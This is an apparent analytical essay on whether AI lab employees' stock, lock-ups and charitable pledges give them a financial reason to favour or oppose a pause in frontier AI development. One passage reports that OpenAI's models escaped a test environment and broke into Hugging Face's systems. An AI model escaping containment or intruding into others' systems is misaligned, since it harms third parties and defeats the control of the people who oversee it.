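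Holding shares carried risk, which makes it a slightly stronger sign of optimism. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* points out that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip company, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, at the expense of staff who had kept theirs. Anthropic's employees could see this before their own company listed.

The low turnout is better evidence about the stake itself. An employee who turned down a chance to sell at a $350 billion valuation chose to keep that part of their financial exposure to a pause. Stock pay is often described as something companies impose on their staff, which is fair for unvested or locked-up shares but not for shares an employee could have sold. If anything, choosing to keep the shares strengthens the incentive, because the stock is now worth several times as much and most of it is locked up.

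The release after the 2026 results will be the first time Anthropic's staff can sell a large part of their holdings at a market price. Even then, outsiders will see only how many shares trade each day, not whether the sellers work on safety.

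## How far a pause would reduce staff wealth

The fraction of an employee's wealth that a pause would erase is the share held in the employer's stock multiplied by the fraction by which the stock's price would fall. Someone with 80 percent of their wealth in a stock that fell by half would lose 40 percent of their wealth. Employees can look up how much of their wealth is in the stock, but they have to estimate the price drop, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has ever paused while its shares traded on a public market.

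### Three employees

Three hypothetical employees each have $10 million before tax, excluding unvested stock. The Anthropic employee has $9.5 million in company shares, nearly all still under the lock-up. The OpenAI employee held only OpenAI stock until selling half of it in a tender offer. The Google employee sold most of their Alphabet shares as they vested and has $3 million left in them. In this example, each person's own employer pauses, and the pause halves the price of Anthropic or OpenAI stock but lowers the price of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, by only 10 percent.

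| Employee | Share of wealth in employer's stock | Fall in price | Pause exposure | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, shares locked up | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | $4.75 million |
| OpenAI, sold half | 50% | 50% | 25% | $2.5 million |
| Google, sells regularly | 30% | 10% | 3% | $0.3 million |

The figure for Alphabet is a guess and may be too low. But even if the stock fell by 30 percent, the Google researcher's exposure would be 9 percent, little more than a third of the OpenAI employee's. Google also owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic's outstanding stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), so a pause at Anthropic alone would reduce the value of that investment but help Google compete.

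Selling stock protects an employee from a pause only if they put the money into assets a pause would not affect. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on the AI story. Suppose the OpenAI employee put the $5 million into an index fund, and an industry-wide pause cut the value of the AI-related part of the market by 20 percent. The fund would fall by 8 percent, and the employee would lose another $400,000.

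### What sets the fall in price

How far the share price would fall depends first on how much of it rests on future growth. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, cites a valuation model that requires annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, five to seven times the current rate. The company was worth $965 billion at the time, so the listing price presumably requires even more revenue.

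A rough model shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose investors would pay eight times annual revenue for Anthropic's existing business if it never trained a stronger model. That comes to about $540 billion, or 36 percent of the $1.5 trillion valuation, and the other 64 percent is the value of expected growth. Suppose too that investors require a return of 12 percent a year, so that profits arriving a year late are worth about 11 percent less today. The fall in price is then:

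fall = 0.36 × a + 0.64 × (1 − k ÷ 1.12^T)

Here *a* is the fraction of its existing business the company loses to rivals, *k* is the fraction of its expected growth it keeps, and *T* is the length of the pause in years. In a coordinated pause, the company loses no existing business to rivals and keeps all of its expected growth, though that growth comes later. In a unilateral pause, it loses some existing business and some expected growth.

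| Pause | Existing business lost | Growth kept | Fall in price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated, 3 months | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Coordinated, 1 year | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| Coordinated, 3 years | 0% | 100% | 18% |
| Unilateral, 3 months | 0% | 90% | 8% |
| Unilateral, 1 year | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Unilateral, 3 years | 75% | 10% | 86% |

The amounts lost to rivals are assumptions, and they would be smaller if customers are loyal. Changing the value of the existing business matters less. If it is valued at four times revenue instead of eight, the one-year losses would be 9 percent for a coordinated pause and 50 percent for a unilateral one. At the original multiple, the Anthropic employee with $9.5 million in shares would lose about $650,000 if everyone pauses and $4.2 million if only Anthropic does.

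A unilateral pause reduces staff wealth much more than a coordinated one because competitors' products keep improving while the company's stay the same. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while Anthropic's own commitments run for years.

The losses should grow faster than the length of the pause, at least at first, because few customers would rebuild their software around another company's model over a three-month gap, but many would have good reason to after a year.

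### When a coordinated pause could be cheap

A coordinated pause might even raise the leading company's stock price. Investors have to allow for the chance that a rival overtakes the leader, and a pause would delay that. The company could also sell each model for longer before replacing it, and would spend less on training. In the model above, a one-year delay costs shareholders nothing if it raises the leader's expected growth by 12 percent.

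A pause would be less favorable to the company in second place than to the leader. Part of the second company's share price reflects investors' hope that it will take the lead, and a pause would keep the companies in their current order. Staff at the two labs could therefore have opposite financial interests in the same agreement, even if they held the same amount of stock.

The 7 percent figure may be too low because it assumes that investors believe the pause will end on time. If they thought it would last forever, they might write off much of the 64 percent of the price that rests on growth, though some would survive because businesses are still adopting existing models. Investors might also take the pause as a sign that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought, and expect tighter regulation afterwards. A pause that covered only American labs would also leave Chinese labs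 free to keep developing their models, which anyone can download and run and which Axios describes as closing the gap.

On balance, a coordinated pause should cost stockholders far less than a pause by one company. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers signed a statement asking for tools to slow the whole field down, which would allow the kind of pause that hurts their shares least.

### Computing bills during a pause

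A company that stops training still has to pay for the computers it has booked. Zinner reports that, of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Mills gives a lower total of $750 billion, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. The three totals probably cover different sets of contracts.

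In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises boards to work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer obligations, cash and staff pay before they approve a launch. For Anthropic, 90 days of commitments at the coming year's rate would be about $17 billion, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. The company could afford that, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it, on top of the $131 billion it already had. Together these would cover three and a half years of commitments at the same rate, even with no revenue.

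The danger would come later, if a long unilateral pause drove customers away while costs continued. Some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, according to Mills, and a missed payment could trigger defaults on other contracts, bring forward debt repayments and cut off access to computing. Shareholders are paid last in a default, so the share price could fall much further than in the model. OpenAI, whose losses exceeded its revenue in accounts leaked in 2026, would probably reach that point sooner.

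Anthropic has some room to adjust. It has underestimated its computing needs in the past, so it could use some of the capacity freed from training to serve customers. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can also end Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX's AI division on 90 days' notice, though an emergency move to other suppliers would cost an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

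Two interruptions in 2026 were similar enough to a pause to compare with these estimates. The first began on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. It restored access after several weeks (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, July 29, 2026).

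While the models were still off, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, presented the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for the coming listing. Any such problem didn't last. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May and about $1.5 trillion in November. On September 6, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 60 percent chance that it would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

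But the shares had no public market price in June and July. They could have lost a third of their value in the first week of the suspension and recovered by September without changing these figures. Rapid revenue growth over the summer would also have hidden a moderate loss in share value.

The suspension also differed from a pause in development. It stopped Anthropic from selling its best finished models, which a pause would let it keep selling, and it did not forbid the company to train the next one. It may have slowed that training, though, because Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged, and the order applied to the company's own foreign staff. Investors could also expect the government to lift the order. The episode suggests that a lab can lose its newest products for several weeks without lasting damage to its valuation, but it provides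 no estimate of the effect of a year without new models.

The third quarter offers better evidence of how falling behind affects a company's value. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in three months, which Mowshowitz calls poor by its standards. He attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. From prediction markets, he estimates that the news lowered Anthropic's value by about 4 percent. However, traders already knew about the weaker period, so they had probably priced in some of the damage.

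### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause that covered only parts of frontier development. Nolan reports that OpenAI also shut down the research model involved, which it had never meant to release.

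OpenAI's partial halt was closer to a real pause than the suspension of Fable 5, because OpenAI chose it and it affected development. But it was small, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. Axios does not report how long the halt lasted or which projects it covered, which outsiders would need to know to judge what it cost.

The only price from around that time is the one in OpenAI's August buyback, which was unchanged from March. OpenAI set that price itself, so it doesn't show that the halt cost shareholders nothing. The price would have been the same if outside investors had privately marked the company down by 20 percent or up by 50.

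Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so a future pause would produce better evidence, but a small effect would still be hard to see. On November 20, its second day of trading, the stock closed at $88.91, down 8.5 percent from the previous close. That is a larger fall than the model gives for a full year of coordinated pause.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus spends 93 pages on risks to the business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company tells investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models (Mills), and that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use (Sharma). In effect, Anthropic is warning that it might slow down at its shareholders' expense. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and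 risky* similarly advised investors to watch for safeguards that delay products or limit what the best models can earn.

Anthropic also warns that its models could improve faster than its safety measures, which could lead to accidents and government intervention, and that a serious accident involving another company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic too. So a pause that prevented an accident might save shareholders money. In that case, comparing the share price during the pause with today's price would overstate what the pause cost them.

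None of this shows how large the cost would be. Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect a company from lawsuits, so they have every reason to list a danger whether its probability is 1 percent or 40 percent. But investors had these warnings when they paid $83 a share, so the price must include some allowance for a pause.

Anthropic's share price probably includes only a tiny discount for the risk of a pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* mentions a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause under its scaling policy, where the odds had fallen from about a third to about 2 percent by June. If shareholders agreed with those odds and expected a pause to cut the price by 44 percent, they would have discounted the shares by less than 1 percent. Nearly all of the loss would then come when the company announced the pause, and employees under a lock-up would be unable to sell as the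 price fell.

### Unvested stock and future pay

The $10 million examples leave out unvested stock, which may be most of what a recent hire has. If the Anthropic employee also had $6 million in RSUs vesting over the next three years, a one-year unilateral pause would reduce the value of those RSUs by $2.7 million, bringing the total loss to about $6.9 million. An employee laid off during the pause would lose the whole $6 million, on top of the fall in the value of their vested shares. Options granted shortly before the pause with an exercise price close to the market price would be worth nothing if exercised during it.

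Future grants partly offset this loss. Companies often set the size of a new grant in dollars, so a lower share price gives the employee more shares. A $1 million grant is about 12,000 shares at $83 and about 21,700 at $46, roughly the price after a 44 percent fall. If the price later returned to $83, the second grant would be worth $1.8 million. A temporary fall can therefore benefit someone who joined last month, has little vested stock and expects to stay for years, but it hurts a colleague who has already earned most of the stock they will ever get. This assumes that the company keeps making grants of the same dollar size, which a paused company under financial pressure might not do.

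Because of the job market, a pause by every lab could reduce some employees' wealth more than a pause by their company alone, the reverse of the usual comparison. If only their company pauses, employees can move to a rival that is still building stronger models, and a good researcher might get a generous offer. If every lab pauses, their shares lose less value, but no rival is competing to hire people who train frontier models. Stock made up about two thirds of staff costs at OpenAI's London office in 2025, so a weaker hiring market could cost a young researcher there more than the fall in value of the shares they already own. Safety researchers would face less risk, since the labs would presumably want more of their work during a pause.

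## Whether the shares pay off if advanced AI goes badly

A pause costs shareholders money only if continuing development would have turned out well. If AI instead causes an accident that ruins the company, its shares may be worth nothing, so staff who own stock have a financial reason to be careful about such accidents. Their shares give them much less reason to be careful about human extinction, because any cash they held instead would be worthless too.

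Some staff think AI could cause human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. The following month, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

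### What the shares are worth in each outcome

AI could go badly in several ways, and they affect the stock very differently.

| Outcome | Employer's shares | Cash and other savings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Worthless | Worthless |
| Accident that ruins the employer | Worthless or nearly so | Mostly keep their value |
| Government seizure | Whatever compensation the government pays | Mostly keep their value |
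| Extreme concentration of wealth in AI owners | Enormously valuable, if the employer is among the winners | Depends on what they are invested in |
| Commercial disappointment | Far below today's price | Cash is safe, other AI stocks fall |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that extinction takes the return on both stocks and bonds to −100 percent. Switching from stocks to bonds therefore gives an investor no protection against extinction, although it can help in an ordinary disaster, such as a war or a depression, when bonds usually hold up better.

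Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a formula that makes the same point. Let M be what an investor would pay today for an extra dollar in some particular future. The price of an asset is the average of M times its payoff, over all possible futures. After extinction M is zero, so for two assets A and B that pay out on the same date:

price of A ÷ price of B = E[M × A | M > 0] ÷ E[M × B | M > 0]

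Here E means the average, and the condition M > 0 restricts it to futures in which money still has a use. The probability of extinction has dropped out. Fear of extinction therefore lowers the price of both assets in the same proportion, and gives an employee no reason to prefer one to the other. (A share is still somewhat more exposed than a short-term bond, because most of its profits lie further ahead.)

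An accident that ruins the employer is different, because the rest of the economy carries on. Lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban might make the stock worthless. An employee who had kept all their shares would then lose their full value, while a colleague who had sold would still have the money. This is the case where owning the stock gives someone an extra reason for caution.

Seizure is harder to judge. Chow and colleagues think a government might nationalize a company that had built transformative AI, to spread the benefits. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes property, but a court could set a price far below what shareholders had hoped for. Governments can also hurt a lab without seizing it. In June 2026 the US Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. A pause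 might delay a seizure, since a government has less reason to take over a company whose technology has stopped advancing. But an employee who fears seizure can also sell their shares rather than rely on a pause.

Extreme concentration of wealth would harm most people but greatly benefit shareholders. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans. Workers would probably become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI, and ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, so inequality would rise unless governments intervened. Employees who expect this outcome have a financial reason to keep their shares and to oppose anything that might let another company win.

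If AI disappoints commercially, only investors are hurt. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, were expected to spend about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. An employee who expects AI to disappoint has reason to sell their shares but gains nothing from a pause, which would only make the price fall sooner.

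### When a pause pays on share value alone

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that leaves the shares worthless, and X their value if all goes well. With a pause, these become p′ and X′. The shares are worth (1 − p)X on average without the pause and (1 − p′)X′ with it, so the pause makes the holder richer on average only if:

X′ ÷ X > (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p′)

Suppose the pause cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947, so the shareholder gains financially only if the pause lowers the value the shares would otherwise have reached by less than about 5.3 percent. If the pause removed the whole risk, that limit would be 10 percent.

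If a one-year coordinated pause lowers the share price by about 7 percent, it has to cut the risk of advanced AI going badly from 10 percent to roughly 3 percent before shareholders come out ahead. If a unilateral pause lowers the price by 44 percent, it benefits shareholders financially only if the risk is above 44 percent and the pause would eliminate it. Few employees are likely to believe both, since those who did would probably quit.

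The formula treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained, which is unrealistic for someone with nearly everything in one stock. Suppose an accident would destroy the company's stock but leave employees' other assets alone, and that every halving of wealth hurts equally (log utility). An employee with 95 percent of their wealth in the stock would then accept a fall of up to 15 percent in the share price to cut the risk of the accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. Someone with only 30 percent in the stock would accept about 6 percent. Concentrated holdings therefore make people more cautious about accidents, enough to support a coordinated pause that costs shareholders little, but nowhere near enough to support a unilateral pause that costs them a lot.

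The formula also assumes that the holder keeps the shares until the outcome is known. An employee who can sell earlier gets a price that depends on how buyers judge the risk of catastrophe, whatever the employee believes. If buyers ignore that risk, an employee who puts it at 10 percent can still sell at the full price and spend the money before any catastrophe. A pause before the sale would cost that employee the full drop in share price, and the lower risk would not offset the loss because buyers had never discounted the shares for it.

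Bond markets give some evidence on what buyers believe. Chow and colleagues show that, in standard theory, people save less when they expect either extinction or very rapid growth, which pushes up long-term interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell instead. The drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

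In the study's simplest model, the average release led investors either to expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. There are other possible explanations, such as AI profits going mostly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, which would lower yields whatever investors believed about extinction. The study also measures only changes in belief, not how much fear prices already reflected. Still, the results show no sign that investors become more frightened each time a stronger model comes out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes how hard it is for public investors to weigh such risks at all, and buyers who can't weigh a risk may well ignore it when deciding what to pay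 for shares.

A lock-up can make staff more careful, because the wealth of employees who cannot sell still depends on what the company does next. But Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages over months, and the worst risks may be years away.

### Adding the holder's own life

Extinction would also kill the shareholder, and most people value their lives at far more than their stock. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a way to count both in the same units. He values a year of life for an average American at around $250,000, based on what people typically give up to reduce their risk of death. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. With log utility, the value of a year is:

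u(c) = 6 + ln(c)

Here c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the ordinary amount, and being dead counts as zero.

Suppose an employee has about $20 million, all of it in company stock. At a 4 percent return, that supports spending of $800,000 a year, 20 times the ordinary $40,000. A year of this life is worth 6 + ln(20), or about 9 units. A year at ordinary spending is already worth 6 units, so the other $760,000 adds only about 3.

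Now suppose a pause would halve the employee's wealth. A year would then be worth 6 + ln(10), or about 8.3 units. Starting from a 10 percent risk of extinction, the employee is better off with the pause if:

(1 − p′) × 8.3 > 0.90 × 9.0

The risk has to fall to about 2.5 percent. If the employee had already sold half the shares, the same price drop would take away only a quarter of their wealth. A year would then be worth about 8.7 units, and the risk would need to fall only to about 7 percent.

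On share value alone, even eliminating a 10 percent risk would not make up for a pause that halved the share price. An employee who accepts such a pause does so to protect their own life, and they would have that reason without owning any stock. A colleague with $20 million in government bonds faces the same risk of death but would lose almost nothing in a pause, so even a small reduction in risk would persuade them. Owning stock therefore increases the reduction in risk an employee would need before accepting a pause, even if they badly want to live.

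The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how far the risk must fall from 10 percent when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Nothing sold | Half sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Wealth allows 10 times ordinary consumption | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Wealth allows twice ordinary consumption | No reduction is enough | 6.0% |
| Pause lowers the share price by 7 percent | 9.3% | 9.6% |
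| Extra money matters much less to the rich (risk aversion of 2) | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe comes in 10 years, with 40 years left to live | No reduction is enough | 5.9% |

In practice, the size of the price fall matters most. If a coordinated pause lowers the share price by 7 percent, reducing the risk by less than one percentage point would be enough to make up for the loss, and a worried employee could easily believe a pause would do that.

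Risk aversion matters just as much. With risk aversion of 2, the worth of a year becomes 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich a person gets. Spending 20 times the ordinary amount is worth 6.95 units and spending 10 times is worth 6.90, so halving a fortune makes little difference. Jones found the same sensitivity when he asked how long a society should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The answer was 40 years with log utility, at a total risk of about one in three, and four and a half years with risk aversion of 2, at a total risk of 4 percent. Under either assumption, doubling the annual risk to 2 percent made it best not to use the AI at all.

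Jones prefers the higher values, partly because log utility implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. That preference seems right for personal spending, since a tenth house probably adds little. But many AI lab employees want money for causes or influence, and a second $10 million given away may do nearly as much good as the first. For them, log utility could understate how much they would lose from a pause, although donations made after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

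The starting risk also matters. In the original example, the employee's chance of survival has to rise by about 8 percent to make up for halved wealth. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would accept a pause that lowered it to 13 percent, but someone who puts it at 5 percent would refuse even a pause that eliminated it. Two colleagues who hold the same stock and value their lives equally could therefore disagree about a pause just because one thinks the risk is higher.

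The last row of the table matters because people discount distant dangers even without meaning to. If the catastrophe is ten years away, the employee first enjoys ten years of wealth and loses only three quarters of their remaining life. A selfish employee with log utility would then not give up half their wealth to remove a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

AI might also cure diseases, which strengthens the case against waiting. In Jones's model, with risk aversion of 2, the largest extinction risk worth taking rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent if AI would also halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. But that result compares using AI with never using it, while a one-year pause only delays the cures by a year. On these figures, the delay raises each person's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points. The true figure would be much lower for a healthy 30-year-old, but for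 someone seriously ill it could be high enough to decide whether a pause is worth it.

Jones adds that waiting may be best if the risk can be reduced first. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, examines that choice. Its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, and the new results favor a pause under some assumptions.

### Harm to other people

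Jones's calculations are for a whole society, in which everyone shares the growth and the risk. An employee with shares personally gains from a higher share price, but nearly all of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe are strangers to that employee.

Suppose the employee with $20 million cares about each of ten relatives and friends as much as about themselves, and that these people have ordinary living standards and no claim on the stock. Each of their lives adds 6 units a year. To justify halving the employee's wealth, the risk then has to fall only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, instead of to 2.5 percent. Adding eight billion strangers, even at a tiny weight each, makes almost any reduction in risk worthwhile. An employee who cares much about other people should therefore reach nearly the same answer with the stock as without it, provided they think clearly about the risk. *The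 Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even with log utility.

An employee who thinks only as an investor can ignore most of the harm advanced AI might cause, because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion causes an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. Even if the victims recover the company's full value, the shareholders lose $1.5 trillion, and the victims, their insurers and governments bear the other $8.5 trillion.

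If the chance of that accident is 1 percent, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $15 billion. A pause that removed the risk and cost shareholders $50 billion would benefit the world but leave them worse off. An employee who owns 0.001 percent of the company, a $15 million stake, would give up $500,000 to avoid an expected loss of $150,000. Both of the employee's figures would be the same if the accident were ten times as destructive.

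Limited liability protects people only as owners, so a researcher who deliberately hid a dangerous test result might still face a lawsuit or prosecution. That risk is a reason to be honest regardless of whether the researcher owns stock. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to enforce liability of any kind.

Disclosure rules have a similar gap, because a prospectus has to cover only what could hurt investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies should produce a second prospectus for the public. That would at least record the missing $8.5 trillion, though it would not make shareholders pay it.

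### AI shares as insurance

People worried about AI also have a legitimate reason to want AI stock, as insurance against losing their salary. If AI takes over most paid work, people who live on wages will be in trouble and the owners of AI will be rich, so the shares will pay off just as the salary disappears.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an economic model based on this idea. In the model, AI moves income from workers to the people who control it, and each household's share depends on its existing wealth. That gives everyone a reason to build up capital before AI arrives.

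*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how such insurance would affect share prices. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises the economy's total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25 percent poorer. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 percent to 32 percent, and their payouts more than triple. Households bid up AI stocks because the stocks pay well when households are poorer. If the chance of the leap is 1 percent a year, AI stocks sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks for 13.3 times.

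The premium depends on most investors being unable to buy the best insurance, which is stock in private AI companies. Lab staff are among the few who own this stock. They may need the insurance because AI could replace their own work, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

Chen suggests that some calls to slow AI come from people who cannot insure themselves against it. In his model, a cautious household without access to private AI stock may prefer to block AI even when the total gains exceed the losses, whereas one with full access would let it go ahead. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface and parts of an appendix, and Chen warns in the preface that this result is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction. The corrected result is still relevant to staff with large stakes, who no longer need to fear poverty from AI and so have lost one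 of the main reasons other people have for wanting it to slow down.

As insurance, though, the shares pay nothing after extinction. In Chen's model, a 20 percent chance that the leap kills everyone cuts the price of AI stocks from 26.5 times dividends to 20.5. The shares also pay only if the lab that issued them wins, and Chow and colleagues note that the firm that builds transformative AI may not be one that investors can buy today. A spread of AI stocks would be better insurance than shares in one lab, and would leave the employee with less to lose if their own company paused alone.

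A society in which most people had lost their incomes might also tax AI owners heavily or take their shares, which would reduce what the shares pay, though the employee might then need them less. Chen considers an extreme scenario in which total output grows tenfold but the typical household's consumption halves. In that scenario, a 30 percent tax on AI owners would leave the household with three and a half times its original consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money.

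Fast growth also might not raise share prices before it arrives. Chow and colleagues point out that it increases future profits but also raises the interest rates investors use to discount them. If people are very reluctant to trade spending now for spending later, the higher rates outweigh the higher profits and stocks in general fall. An employee who needed to sell then would find the shares worth less as insurance than expected, although an AI company's profits should grow faster than most.

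Even where shares do insure employees against losing their work to AI, that is a weak reason to oppose a coordinated pause, which would delay the job losses along with the payout. It is a stronger reason to oppose a unilateral pause, since the employee's company could fall behind while rivals kept automating everyone's work. But employees need only a limited amount of this insurance. A recent hire with $300,000 in stock and a career that AI may soon end has good reason to keep the stock. Someone with $20 million in stock could move most of it into other investments and still be safe from all but the worst outcomes, in which the stock would probably be worthless anyway.

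## Charitable pledges of AI lab shares

Employees can also reduce their personal stake in the share price by giving stock away. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged some of their shares to charity, and the company contributes up to three more for each one pledged. A pause would then cost the employee less but the charities a great deal. An employee who cares about those charities may therefore want the share price to stay high as much as before.

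### Anthropic's three channels

Donated Anthropic stock comes from employees, the seven founders and the company. The amounts in the table are based on the listing price of $83.

| Source | Size | Binding? | Who controls it | When it can move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | about $20 billion pledged, $46 billion matched | Yes | The receiving charities, often with advice from the donor | Mostly from spring 2027 |
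| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | No | The founders | Partly from about May 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put the shares in but has set no date for paying out | Anthropic's board | No timetable |

Early Anthropic employees can pledge up to half of their equity, and the company gives three shares for each one pledged. Around 2025 it reduced the match for new hires to one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of their equity, but kept the old terms for people who already had them. One employee who has pledged half describes the pledge as legally binding. The money has to go to 501(c)(3) organizations, the main US category of tax-exempt charity.

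The staff figures come from a TechCrunch estimate, which Canelakes (2026) gives in *'Voluntary, revocable'* as $23 billion pledged and $53 billion matched, at a share price of about $95. The average match is therefore 2.3 to 1, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must belong to people on the early terms. Half the staff take part, but most staff stock remains unpledged. At that share price, employees have pledged about 240 million shares, only 8 percent of the roughly 3.15 billion that staff and other insiders hold.

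The estimate may be low. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the three channels cover roughly 20 percent of its shares. The fund is 5 percent and the founders' pledges are 8 percent, which leaves about 7 percent for staff pledges and the match, compared with less than 5 percent in TechCrunch's figures.

Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic explains in its prospectus that these shares have the same rights as ordinary ones, except that they carry no vote and convert to ordinary stock when an outsider buys them. The charities would therefore lose money in a pause but have no say in the decision.

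Staff can give through a donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity that legally owns the money in it. The donor can't take the money back but can recommend where it goes, and the charity nearly always follows those recommendations. The money can stay in the account for years because, as Canelakes notes, these funds have no annual payout requirement. Many employees must wait until spring 2027 to give most of their shares, since the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales.

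The founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their equity is larger but much less binding. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients. A founder with $20 billion in stock who kept the promise would have $4 billion left, and a pause that halved the share price would then cost them $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Until they give the shares away, though, they would bear the full $10 billion loss, and they could respond to it by deciding to give less.

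Giving the stock away need not weaken the founders' power over a pause. They control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that each founder keeps a say over that share as long as they hold at least 2 percent of the Class A stock they had at the listing. A founder with $20 billion in stock could give away 98 percent and still help decide how to vote the share, but would also still have $400 million at stake.

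In October 2026, Anthropic set up the Public Benefit Fund as a company it owns outright, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and gives workers affected by AI as an example of a problem it could address. It rules out using the stock for lobbying or political giving. Token Runner reports that Anthropic's board will decide what the fund pays out until the board approves a governance structure, and that the fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. Anthropic controls the shares until the fund disposes of them.

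The board may also add up to another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, starting from the listing price. The first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. The stock was already near $120 on December 4, but it has to close above a milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so the board cannot add shares before spring 2027. A 50 percent rise to $124.50 could more than double the fund, from $70 billion to $150 billion, because the original shares would be worth $105 billion and another 2 percent of the company about $45 billion.

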